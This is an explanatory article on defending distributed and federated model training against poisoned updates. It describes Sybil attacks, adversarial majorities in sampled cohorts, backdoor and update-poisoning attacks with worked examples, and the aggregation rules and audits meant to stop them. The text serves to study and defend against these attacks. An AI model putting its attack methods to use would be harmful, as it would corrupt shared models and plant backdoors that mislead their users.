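# Auditing and robust aggregation against poisoned updates when adversaries are a large share of participants

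## How distributed training works and what a poisoned update does

Distributed training uses many computers to train one machine-learning model. Each computer works through its own portion of the training data, and the results are used to update the shared model. Large companies train this way inside their data centres because one machine would take far too long. Google has also trained models this way on the phones of people who use its keyboard, and in recent years strangers have pooled graphics processors over the internet to train language models.

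A company controls the machines in its own data centre but not its customers' phones, and nobody controls all the machines in an open network. When training runs on phones or an open network, some machines may send back false results, through malice or a fault, and these enter the shared model along with the true ones. Most defences assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the participants send false results. If that assumption fails, how much protection remains depends on the training process, and above all on who can see the data.

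### One round of training

The model being trained is a long list of numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient slightly lowers the loss.

In data-parallel training, many computers share the work of finding the gradient. Each of them is a worker (papers on federated learning write "client", and papers on systems without a server write "peer"). A round begins when a central server sends the current parameters x to all n workers. Worker i takes a batch, a small sample of training examples, computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on that batch, and sends it back as its update. The server averages the updates and takes one step:

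x_new = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step. The server then sends out the new parameters and the next round begins. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) present essentially this loop as the standard method they aim to repair.

Honest updates differ because each worker has a different batch. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, model them as independent random draws whose expected value is the true gradient. The average of n updates has a spread around that gradient smaller than a single update's by a factor of √n, which is why updates are averaged. The differences between honest updates also make defense harder, because a defender has to tolerate some disagreement among honest workers.

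Real systems differ from this template. Some have no server, such as the All-Reduce schemes that *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) builds on. In these schemes, the workers exchange pieces of their gradients and compute the average among themselves, so no single machine has to handle n full gradients. When a model is too large for one worker, pipeline parallelism gives each worker one stage of the model instead of a full copy. *SENTINEL* (2026) studies the separate attacks this makes possible.

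Workers may also take many steps alone before they report. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, in a run open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Each worker took 30 steps on its own and then sent the total change in its parameters, compressed more than 146-fold. Each step used 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so one update summarizes the effect of almost 12 million tokens of text. "Update" here means either a single gradient or a parameter change of this kind. In both cases, the last operation is usually an average. In the Covenant-72B run, updates from the workers selected for each round were rescaled and then combined in a plain average.

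### Public data and private data

A second machine can audit a worker's update, meaning recompute it and compare the result with what the worker sent, if the training text is public and a rule fixes which worker processes which part. In the system of Gorbunov and colleagues, every worker can read the full data set and draws its batch with a random seed that all the others know. A machine with the same parameters, data and seed can therefore compute the same gradient, up to rounding differences between machines. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar arrangement, in which the system allocates samples to workers. Because this gives each worker a prescribed update, *DRACO* can define an adversarial worker as one that "does not return the prescribed gradient update".

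McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* so that phones could help train a model while their photographs and typed messages stayed on the device. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with training in a data centre, where any worker can read any part of the data set rather than only its own. The scale differs too. A typical phone application draws on a population of between a million and ten billion devices, picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and will probably never use most of them twice.

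In such a system, only the phone has its data, so nobody else can recompute its update. It is also unclear what counts as a correct update, since a dishonest phone can compute an accurate gradient on invented data. Avent and colleagues conclude that defences that repeat work or shuffle data among workers cannot be applied directly to this setting. Google's older system also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects the phone's owner, but the server cannot see individual updates and so can neither recompute nor compare them.

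Private data makes it harder to spot poisoned updates by comparing them, even when the server sees every update. If someone types mostly in Welsh, their phone will send honest updates that look unusual next to the others. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result when workers' data differ in this way and some workers are adversaries.

Private data, however, rules out checking the computation only when the phones themselves do the computing. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google now uses for its keyboard models. Devices upload their training data in encrypted form, and the keys go only to published programs that run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a server's processor that can prove to outsiders which code they are running. The servers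 compute the gradients, so a dishonest device could still upload invented data but could not falsify a gradient. Google built this system for privacy, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known security limitations.

### What an adversary may do

An adversary is a worker that may send anything in place of its update. Researchers call such workers Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. The term covers broken hardware as well as attackers. If f of the n workers are adversaries, their share is f/n.

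Adversaries in this literature usually collude, and they know how the server combines updates and what the honest workers are about to send. Chen, Su and Xu also let the set of adversaries change from round to round and let them see all the data, the server's program and the random numbers the server has drawn. In *DRACO*, adversaries also have unlimited computing power. The server is honest in all of these models.

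Random spot checks are useless if adversaries can foresee the server's random draws, because an adversary will behave honestly in the rounds when it is due to be checked. Gorbunov and colleagues use spot checks, so they assume that adversaries know everything except the honest workers' private keys and the inner workings of the random number generator. An audit scheme needs some such limit on what adversaries know, and its guarantees depend on keeping the draw secret.

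Some researchers think the standard adversary, which is omniscient, is too strong. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that assuming omniscience makes guarantees too pessimistic and learning rates needlessly small. It proposes modelling attackers with delayed information or a limited ability to collude. Avent and colleagues also distinguish an attacker who owns one phone, and may get only one chance to take part, from a dishonest organisation that is one of a handful of partners and takes part in nearly every round. A defence that holds against omniscient adversaries also holds against weaker ones, but a proof that omniscient adversaries can defeat a defence does not show that a real attacker could.

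### Ruined models and backdoors

A poisoned update may be part of an untargeted attack or a backdoor attack. An untargeted attack is meant to stop the model from improving or make it give bad answers everywhere. A backdoor attack leaves the model accurate in general but adds a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird but label all other cars correctly. Checking only overall accuracy may therefore miss the backdoor. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they reduce overall performance.

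Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In data poisoning, they alter only the training examples, and the worker then computes its update correctly. In update poisoning, they alter the update itself. An attacker who writes the update directly can send any update that data poisoning could produce, so a defence that stops all update poisoning also stops data poisoning.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared direct manipulation of updates with data poisoning. In a simulated word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 participants who manipulated their updates were enough to make the model show the backdoor behaviour on half of the targeted inputs. Data poisoning needed 400 participants to achieve the same result. In other tests, one participant chosen in a single round installed a backdoor that worked every time immediately afterwards.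 The models were small by present standards, and most of the experiments used ordinary averaging, so the figures do not transfer directly to a large language model or a better aggregation rule. But the 8 participants were only 0.01% of the total, so an honest majority alone did not protect the model in these experiments.

### Why averaging fails

Blanchard and colleagues give a very short proof that averaging cannot withstand even one adversary. Suppose the adversary wants the average to come out as some value U. It adds up the updates of the other n − 1 workers and sends

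n · U − (sum of the other updates).

An adversary that knows the honest updates can make the average of all n updates equal any vector U by sending n · U minus the sum of the honest updates. When the server adds up all the updates, the honest ones cancel, leaving n · U, and dividing by n gives U. The same method works for any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight. The server could give the adversary a weight of zero, but only if it knew which worker was the adversary.

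Suppose each update is a single number and the true gradient is 1.0. Seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, for a total of 7.0. One adversary wants the average of all eight updates to be −1.0, so that the model steps in the wrong direction. It sends 8 × (−1.0) − 7.0 = −15.0. An adversary who had to guess the honest updates would miss the target slightly but do about the same damage.

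A value of −15.0 among numbers close to 1 is easy to spot, and a limit on update size prevents it from having much effect. Lidin and colleagues scale the updates in their run relative to the median size, so that no single worker can dominate by sending a very large one. An adversary therefore does better to send an update of ordinary size that points the wrong way, and to have other adversaries do the same. The two cases below have ten workers each, the true value is still 1.0, and every adversary sends −1.0.

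| | Honest updates | Adversaries' updates | Share of adversaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | −1.0 (three times) | 3/10 | 0.4 |
| Case B | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 | −1.0 (six times) | 6/10 | −0.2 |

The honest workers average exactly 1.0 in both cases. Capping updates at their median size does not weaken the attack, because the median size of the ten updates is 1.0 and the adversaries' updates are already that size. In case A the server steps in the right direction but only 40% of the proper length, so the model still learns, but more slowly. In case B the mean has the wrong sign, so every round makes the model worse. If f of the n workers are adversaries who send −1.0, the mean is 1 − 2f/n, which reaches zero when adversaries make up exactly half of the workers.

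The example greatly simplifies updates by using one number per worker. Real updates have millions or billions of coordinates, and a backdoor can be encoded in a pattern across many of them while the update as a whole looks normal. A defence that stops the example's crude attack on the model's overall progress may still miss a backdoor.

Whoever runs the training can check each of these ten numbers in two ways. The first is to compare it with the others, as a robust aggregation rule does when it replaces the mean with, for example, the median. In case A, seven numbers lie close to 1.0 and three lie far away, so the false ones stand out. In case B, the largest and tightest group is the false one, so the comparison is misleading. The second way is to check whether the number is what that worker should have computed. This requires something outside the adversaries' control, such as a small set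 of trusted data or a second computation on the same batch. In both cases, an honest recomputation for any of the adversaries would give a value near 1.0 instead of −1.0.

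## How adversaries come to hold a large share

In case B above, six of the ten workers were adversaries. An attacker can reach a share like that without breaking into most of a system's machines. They can create fake workers, bring their own machines to a run that anyone may join, or wait for a round in which the server happens to pick mostly adversaries.

### Fake workers

The share f/n counts identities, and one computer can run many of them, so a single attacker can pose as many workers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by John Douceur for the term. To make up a share s of all workers, an attacker facing h honest workers needs h · s/(1 − s) fake ones. Against 1,000 honest workers, 429 fakes make up 30% and 1,001 make up a majority.

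Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, applied this to federated learning. An emulator is a program that imitates an Android phone on an ordinary computer, and one computer can run many copies of it. A fake worker therefore costs far less than a hijacked phone, where the attacker has to get past anti-malware software. The fakes have no genuine training data, but the attack does not need any. The attacker picks a bad model w′ with the same structure as the shared one, for example one with random parameters. In each round, every selected fake receives the current parameters w and sends

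λ · (w′ − w),

which points from the shared model towards the bad one, multiplied by a large factor λ. Because the target never changes, the pushes add up from round to round. Cao and Gong also tried sending random noise, which did much less damage against robust rules, probably because the pushes of different rounds cancelled out.

The simulation had 1,000 genuine workers. With plain averaging, adding 10 fakes reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. The next test used the trimmed mean, a robust rule that drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and gave the server the number of fakes to expect. On a set of shopping records, 100 fakes (9% of all workers) still lowered accuracy by 32%, and 250 fakes (20%) lowered it by 49%. The attack therefore worked well short of a majority, and more fakes would have cost the attacker little. *Fake or Compromised?*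 (2024) also calls fake workers a realistic threat and places this attack at the simplest end of a range ordered by cost and impact.

### Open enrolment

If a run accepts anyone, an attacker can join with real machines and follow the rules until they decide to attack. Gorbunov and colleagues designed their system for runs that rely on volunteers or on an open pool of paid participants, where there may be few honest workers. Their main tests used 16 workers, and an attacker who added 17 machines to 16 honest ones would have a majority. A hardware requirement, such as the eight B200 processors in the Covenant-72B run, makes each machine more expensive but does not limit how many an attacker can bring. An attacker who is banned can also come back under a new name.

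In a network without a server, even a tiny share of adversaries can be too large to tolerate. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) studies workers that can communicate only with their neighbours. An adversary in such a network can send each neighbour a different message, so its influence depends on how much weight honest workers give to their connections with it.

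The proof uses two groups of honest workers, A and B, that want to agree on the average of their numbers. One link joins the groups, and each group also has a link to the same adversary. Everyone in A holds 0. The adversary pretends to be part of another group just like B, but with the opposite number. If B holds 0, the imaginary group holds 1, and the true average is 0. If B holds 1, the imaginary group holds 0, and the true average is 0.5. In both cases, A sees one neighbouring group of zeros and one of ones, so it must get at least one of the averages wrong. One adversary can do this however large the honest groups are.

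### A majority in a single round

Federated learning usually draws only a small cohort of workers in each round (partial participation), so adversaries can be a majority of one cohort even when they are a minority of the population.

Suppose 30% of a very large population are adversaries and the server draws ten workers at random. The chance that exactly k of them are adversaries is

C(10, k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(10−k),

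where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of ten. This gives 3.7% for six adversaries, 0.9% for seven and 0.2% for eight or more. Before rounding, these add up to 4.7%, or about one round in 21. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 0.953^100, which is less than 1%. In another 10% of rounds the cohort splits five against five, and the honest workers have no majority then either.

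Larger cohorts stay closer to the population's average. The share of adversaries in this table is still 30%:

| Workers drawn per round | Rounds with an adversarial majority | Chance of at least one in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 0.09% |

Larger cohorts make an adversarial majority less likely only if the adversaries' overall share is well below half. At 45%, adversaries have a majority in about 13% of cohorts of 100. At 60%, larger cohorts help the adversaries, who have a majority in 63% of cohorts of ten and 97% of cohorts of 100.

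Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn this into a rule for choosing the size of the cohort. If training lasts T rounds and the operator accepts a probability q that adversaries reach half of the cohort in any of them, a cohort of this size is enough:

ln(4T/q) / D + 2, with D = −½ · ln[4 · (f/n) · (1 − f/n)],

where the server rounds the fraction up. D measures how far the share of adversaries is from one half, and it falls to zero as the share approaches half. For 100 rounds and a 1% risk, the formula gives 23 workers per round at a share of 10%, 124 at 30% and 2,111 at 45%. It errs a little on the side of caution, since the table shows that 100 workers are already enough at 30%. But Allouah and colleagues also prove that the server cannot do much better: if the cohort is smaller by more than a constant factor, the risk exceeds q.

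In one study, 150 workers, 30 of them adversaries, trained a model to recognise handwritten characters over 500 rounds. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 workers per round. The study also found that drawing very many workers per round brings little extra benefit. With 1,000 workers, about 20% of them adversaries, drawing 200 per round already keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible.

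*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that allows adversaries to be a majority of the workers sampled in a round but limits the damage they can do. In most rounds, each sampled worker sends only the difference between its gradients at the new and old parameters. If the last step was short, an honest worker's gradient cannot have changed much, so the server can clip each difference to a maximum length proportional to that step. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to a running estimate of the gradient. Even if every worker in the cohort is an adversary, they can move the estimate only a limited distance. Occasionally, at random, the server samples a larger cohort and asks for full gradients to correct the estimate. This cohort must contain enough honest workers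 for the robust rule to work, and the proof still requires adversaries to make up less than half of the population.

In Malinovsky and colleagues' main experiment, 15 honest workers and 5 adversaries trained a simple classifier, and the server drew four workers per round. The adversaries behaved honestly until they were a majority of the drawn workers, which happens in about 3% of draws, and then sent an update pointing back to the model's starting point. The model remained stuck there without clipping but converged to the correct solution with it. For neural networks, they use a related method that they have not proved to work. In a test on handwritten digits, again with 5 adversaries among 20 workers, none of the robust rules they tried withstood the same attack without clipping.

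Allouah and colleagues object to the occasional large rounds. Their analysis gives an error that grows as those rounds become rarer, but the rounds must be rare to limit computation. The error also depends on how much honest workers' data differ, and it disappears if everyone uses the same data, as in the experiment with the simple classifier. The objection therefore matters most for private data on phones.

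### How large a share is realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that adversaries control nowhere near 30% of participants in any real phone service. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a 25% share would control 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost more than $6 billion at the price they quote, about $25 per device. Hijacking them would mean evading anti-malware software and keeping the malicious code up to date with the app, and an attacker who managed this could use the phones for bank fraud instead. They put the realistic maximum share at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning.

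When 0.01% of participants sent false updates and the server used a plain average, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust based on such results, but this is too generous, as they describe a smaller fall elsewhere in the paper, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with robust aggregation rules, a 1% share of adversaries lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. However, they tested only untargeted attacks. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 0.01% of participants was enough to plant a backdoor.

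These limits also assume that the operator has already stopped Sybil attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation, the checks that a genuine device is behind each account, before it uses federated learning. Cao and Gong reply that hijacking phones is expensive, but an attacker can avoid that cost by using an emulator. They therefore disagree mainly about whether attestation would keep emulators out, which neither group tested. Cao and Gong also point out that an adversary selected near the end of training can do damage that later rounds have no time to repair.

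Recent work has not settled the dispute. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) side with Shejwalkar and colleagues, having found that several attacks lose much of their effect under practical conditions. They calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 workers per round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of holding at least four of the 10 places. But an attacker who can wait for a favourable round needs far fewer. One who controls 30 workers would hold six or more places in about 4% of rounds. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and list no defence against poisoning for 11 of them, so users of those platforms depend heavily on adversaries being a small share of participants.

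Other papers from 2026 still allow for large shares. *XFED* (2026) tests an attack with between 1% and 30% adversaries among 10,000 workers, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence for any share below half. None of these papers counts the adversaries in a working service. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits from surveys and conversations with experts, and Cao and Gong added fake participants to a simulation. The low figures are plausible for a phone app with a billion users and good attestation. They do not apply to an open run with a few dozen machines, where an attacker needs far fewer machines to gain a large share.

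### Making identities costly

An operator can make it harder for an adversary to gain a large share by requiring each identity to supply a scarce resource. Gorbunov and colleagues require computing power. In their system, an untrusted newcomer computes gradients and publishes a signed hash of each, but the other workers leave its updates out of the average. Workers chosen at random recompute some of these gradients, and the newcomer becomes trusted after T successful checks. If it skips a gradient or fails a check, the others ban it. The system admits at most one untrusted worker for every two trusted ones, and later arrivals wait in a queue.

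Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by spreading one processor over several identities. Suppose they have two identities and compute honestly for one with probability r and for the other the rest of the time. The expected number that become trusted is

r^T + (1 − r)^T.

With T = 10 and an even split, this is 0.002, compared with 1 if the processor works for only one identity. The adversaries' share of trusted identities therefore roughly matches their share of computing power. It can be slightly higher, because adversaries can approve one another without doing the checks and use the time saved to run extra identities. The system therefore requires adversaries to hold somewhat less than half of the computing power.

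A banned attacker can return but has to repeat the whole trial period, which takes about 143 rounds on average with 100 workers, 10 checks per round, a 30% share of adversaries and T = 10. Gorbunov and colleagues advise setting T high enough for the model to recover from the last attack and make progress before the attacker returns. They offer the rule as a heuristic and prove convergence only for a fixed group of workers. The rule works only with public data and does not stop an attacker who can rent most of the computing power.

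Requiring a deposit forces an attacker to put up money for each identity. If each worker deposits $100 and loses it if caught cheating, an attacker needs a little over $100,000 to outnumber 1,000 honest workers. An attacker who is never caught gets the money back, so a deposit deters cheating only if the operator can prove that an update was false. Deposits may also discourage honest volunteers, leaving the attacker fewer workers to outnumber.

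Attestation limits an attacker to the number of devices they can obtain. Proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different human being, limits them to the number of people they can recruit. He et al. mention proof of personhood and blockchains as examples of the heavyweight mechanisms that networks without a central authority sometimes need against Sybil attacks.

A similarity check allows an attacker many identities but is meant to make the extra ones useless. The best-known example is FoolsGold, which compares the directions of the updates that workers have sent so far and gives less weight to workers whose updates are very alike. The idea is that honest workers with private data will send different updates, while one attacker's fake workers will all send updates in the same direction. Such a check does not need an honest majority, and a large group of fakes is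 easier to spot than a small one. Consistent with this, *XFED* reports that FoolsGold did poorly against a few attackers and better against many, though it calls the method very unreliable overall.

The fake workers in Cao and Gong's attack all send the same vector, so a check for similar updates should catch them. Cao and Gong tested the attack only against the median, the trimmed mean and a cap on the size of updates. An attacker who expects a similarity check can add different noise to each fake worker's update. The check could also penalise honest workers if all workers train on the same public data, because honest updates may then look alike.

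## Robust aggregation rules and how they work below half

A server that sees every update but does not know which ones are false can still limit the damage by replacing the average with a different calculation. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) traces such calculations to work on robust statistics in the 1980s. Researchers adapted them to distributed training from 2017 onwards, and newer methods still compete with those early rules. All of these rules need adversaries to be fewer than half of the workers, and no rule that only compares updates can avoid this limit.

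Case A from earlier shows how each rule works. Its honest updates were 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and its three false ones were all −1.0, which lowered the plain average from 1.0 to 0.4.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values that the workers sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if n is even. In case A the fifth and sixth values are both 0.9, so the median is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the adversaries had sent −1,000, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

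For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the q smallest and q largest of the n workers' values and averages the remaining n − 2q. The server normally sets q to the number of adversaries it expects. With q = 3, it drops the three false values and also 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, then averages the remaining 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 to get 0.9. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied how close rules of this kind come to the best accuracy that any method can achieve under attack. Both rules need little computation, since the work grows in proportion to n · d, where d is the number of parameters.

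Handling each parameter separately can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose three workers have different data and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each parameter then has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the update leaves the model unchanged.

The geometric median treats each update as one point in space. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

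‖y − g₁‖ + ‖y − g₂‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖.

The geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances to the updates, whereas minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average. Because the distances aren't squared, a distant update pulls the result no harder than a near one. For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so case A again gives 0.9. With more parameters there is no simple formula, so the server approximates the answer by repeatedly taking weighted averages that give distant updates less weight.

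In Chen, Su and Xu's method, the server divides the n updates into k groups, averages each group to reduce noise, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Larger groups give less noisy averages, but one adversary can corrupt a whole group's average, so the server needs more than 2f groups to be sure that most contain no adversaries. With 1,000 workers and 20 adversaries, 50 groups of 20 would be enough, and averaging would cut the noise in the honest updates by a factor of about 4.5. Case A has too many adversaries for this method. If the server made five pairs and each adversary landed in a different pair, three of the five averages would be close to zero or below it, and so would their median.

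Chen, Su and Xu prove that the method tolerates any share of adversaries up to a little below one half. Their proof assumes that the loss function has a single lowest point, which is true for simple models such as linear regression but not for neural networks.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, returns one of the updates it receives. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates, scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and selects the one with the lowest score. In the version that Bareilles and colleagues analyse, each score covers the n − f − 1 nearest other updates.

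In case A that means six neighbours. The two honest workers who sent 1.0 have the lowest score, 0.16. Each adversary scores 14.46 because only two of its six neighbours are accomplices at distance zero, and the other four are honest workers far away. With five neighbours, as in some papers, 0.9 and 1.0 tie for the lowest score.

Krum requires a lot of computation because the work of calculating distances grows with n² · d. For 1,000 workers, the server has to compare about 500,000 pairs of updates, each with as many values as the model has parameters. Krum also loses the main benefit of having many workers, since a single honest update is much noisier than an average.

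MultiKrum restores some of that benefit by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 7, it keeps only the seven honest workers in case A and returns 1.0. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues say their 2026 proof that it is robust was the first.

The server can also use the same distances to prepare the updates for another rule. In nearest-neighbour mixing, it replaces each update with the average of that update and its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours. In case A, this changes all seven honest values to 1.0 and the three false ones to about 0.09, so the median becomes 1.0 instead of 0.9.

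### CenteredClip

CenteredClip, from a 2021 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, keeps every update but limits how far each one can pull. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the result of the previous round, and computes

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

An update within distance τ of v counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it lay at distance τ from v in the same direction. The server usually repeats this step a few times, and each adversary can move v by at most τ/n per pass.

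If v starts at 1.0 in case A and τ is 0.3, the three adversaries together pull v down by 0.09 in the first pass, to 0.91. The next two passes give 0.87 and 0.86. If v starts at 0 instead, the limit also restricts the honest workers' pull, and v reaches only 0.36 after three passes. The rule therefore depends on a good starting point, though it can catch up from a poor one over several rounds.

CenteredClip also depends on its clipping radius, τ. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) set τ to 10 when they trained a model to sort small photographs into ten classes. Under an attack with very large updates, the model's accuracy fell to 10% with CenteredClip, no better than guessing, but was 78% with the median. The radius was probably too large for the gradients in that test. Gorbunov and colleagues use CenteredClip in their system without a server, with random audits as a further safeguard.

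### How far the result can be off

To compare the rules, researchers ask how far the result can lie from the average of the honest updates. A rule has a robustness coefficient of κ if

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

holds for all possible updates, whichever n − f workers are the honest ones. The variance is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. In case A it is 0.023, and the median misses by 0.1, so the ratio is 0.44.

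Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a κ below f/(n − 2f). This bound is 0.75 for three adversaries among ten workers, 4.5 for 45 among 100, and 24.5 for 49 among 100. Even the best rule therefore becomes much less accurate as adversaries approach half of the workers.

In the next table, the limits on κ for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. The limits for the other rules come from formulas that Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) collect in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

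| Rule | Result in case A | Proven upper limit on κ at 3/10 | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 12.3 | n · d |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 7.9 | n · d |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 12.3 | n · d per pass |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.0 | 10.2 | n² · d |
| MultiKrum, m = 7 | 1.0 | 7.8 | n² · d |
| CenteredClip, three passes from 1.0 | 0.86 | not listed | n · d per pass |

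A κ of 12.3 would allow the result to be off by up to 3.5 standard deviations of the honest updates. The true worst case may be milder, because these figures are only what the proofs can guarantee. They do not show which rules work best in practice.

### Guessing the number of adversaries

The trimmed mean and Krum need f as an input, but the server does not know f. Chen, Zhang and Huang work out what happens if the server uses a guess f̂ instead.

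If the server underestimates the number of adversaries, the error has no upper limit, because a false value that survives trimming can be as extreme as the adversary likes. In case A, if the server expects two adversaries and trims two values from each end, one false value survives and the result falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the adversaries had sent −1,000, the result would be about −166.

A guess that is too high does limited harm. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that the best possible κ is then proportional to

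f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 100 workers and 10 adversaries, this fraction is 0.125 for a correct guess of 10, 0.5 for a guess of 30, and 1.2 for a guess of 49. Since κ refers to the squared error, the error itself roughly triples as the guess rises from 10 to 49. Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing stays within a constant factor of this limit, although the factor in the proof is 84.

Drawing a new cohort each round makes f harder to guess, because it changes from round to round. If 30% of a large population are adversaries and the server draws 50 workers, the average cohort contains 15 adversaries. A guess of 15 would be too low in 43% of rounds, and a guess of 20 in about 5%. A cautious operator has to guess well above the average and accept the loss of accuracy in ordinary rounds.

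This loss remains even if there are no adversaries. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the worst-case error without an attack grows with the number of adversaries that a rule can tolerate. Suppose seven workers send 0, three send 1, and all ten are honest, so the correct average is 0.3. A rule that tolerates three adversaries must return exactly 0, because the three who sent 1 might be lying and the other seven agree. The squared error is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the ratio of error to variance is 3/7. For n workers and f̂ tolerated adversaries, the same argument gives a ratio of f̂/(n − f̂). The model would learn nothing from the three honest workers who sent 1, who could be people who type in Welsh.

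Yang and colleagues find a similar conflict in how quickly training converges, and their experiments support it. However, the loss does not appear in every experiment. Ergisi and colleagues tested workers with very different data and no attack. In one setting, plain averaging reached 75% accuracy, and the median after nearest-neighbour mixing reached 77%. The proofs describe the least favourable data, and a real data set may be less difficult.

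### False updates that look honest

In case A the false updates lie far from the honest ones. If the three adversaries had instead sent 0.8, the same as the lowest honest value, the median and the trimmed mean would still be 0.9, as far from the correct 1.0 as before, but nothing in the list would look suspicious. A robust rule has to accept values within the spread of honest updates, so colluding adversaries can bias the result by all sending values on the same side of that spread.

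A shift of 0.1 does little harm when the true gradient is 1.0. Near the end of training, the true gradient shrinks but the noise from random batches does not. If the gradient has fallen to 0.1, the same shift cancels the step.

The shift also adds up from round to round. Random errors of 0.1 partly cancel and leave a total of about 1 after 100 rounds, but a shift of 0.1 in the same direction each round adds up to 10. According to He and colleagues, the most effective attacks at the time of their paper exploited the variance of honest gradients and accumulated bias over time.

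Poisoned updates are easier to hide in large models. If honest updates differ from their average by about σ in each of d parameters, their total distance from it is about σ · √d. An update can therefore contain a small, consistent error in every parameter and still be no farther from the average than an honest one. Rules that use only total distance, such as Krum, have trouble detecting such an update. Ergisi and colleagues used a model with 1.3 million parameters, for which √d is about 1,145.

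### Averaging over time

Momentum reduces the honest spread that adversaries can hide in. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t),

where β is often 0.9. The server then applies its robust rule to these running averages. He and colleagues credit the 2021 paper on CenteredClip, among others, with showing that momentum provably defends against attacks that build up over time.

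If a worker's noise is independent from one round to the next, momentum multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 this is about 0.053, so the standard deviation falls to 23% of what it was. The honest values in case A would then typically lie between about 0.95 and 1.07, and a false value of 0.8 would stand out. Adversaries can still push the result in one direction, but each push must be much smaller. The disadvantage is that the average includes gradients from earlier rounds, when the model had slightly different parameters.

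Momentum does not remove lasting differences between workers. A phone with mostly Welsh text sends unusual gradients in every round, so their average over time is also unusual. Momentum also requires each worker to take part often enough to build up an average, which rules out most phones in a large federated service.

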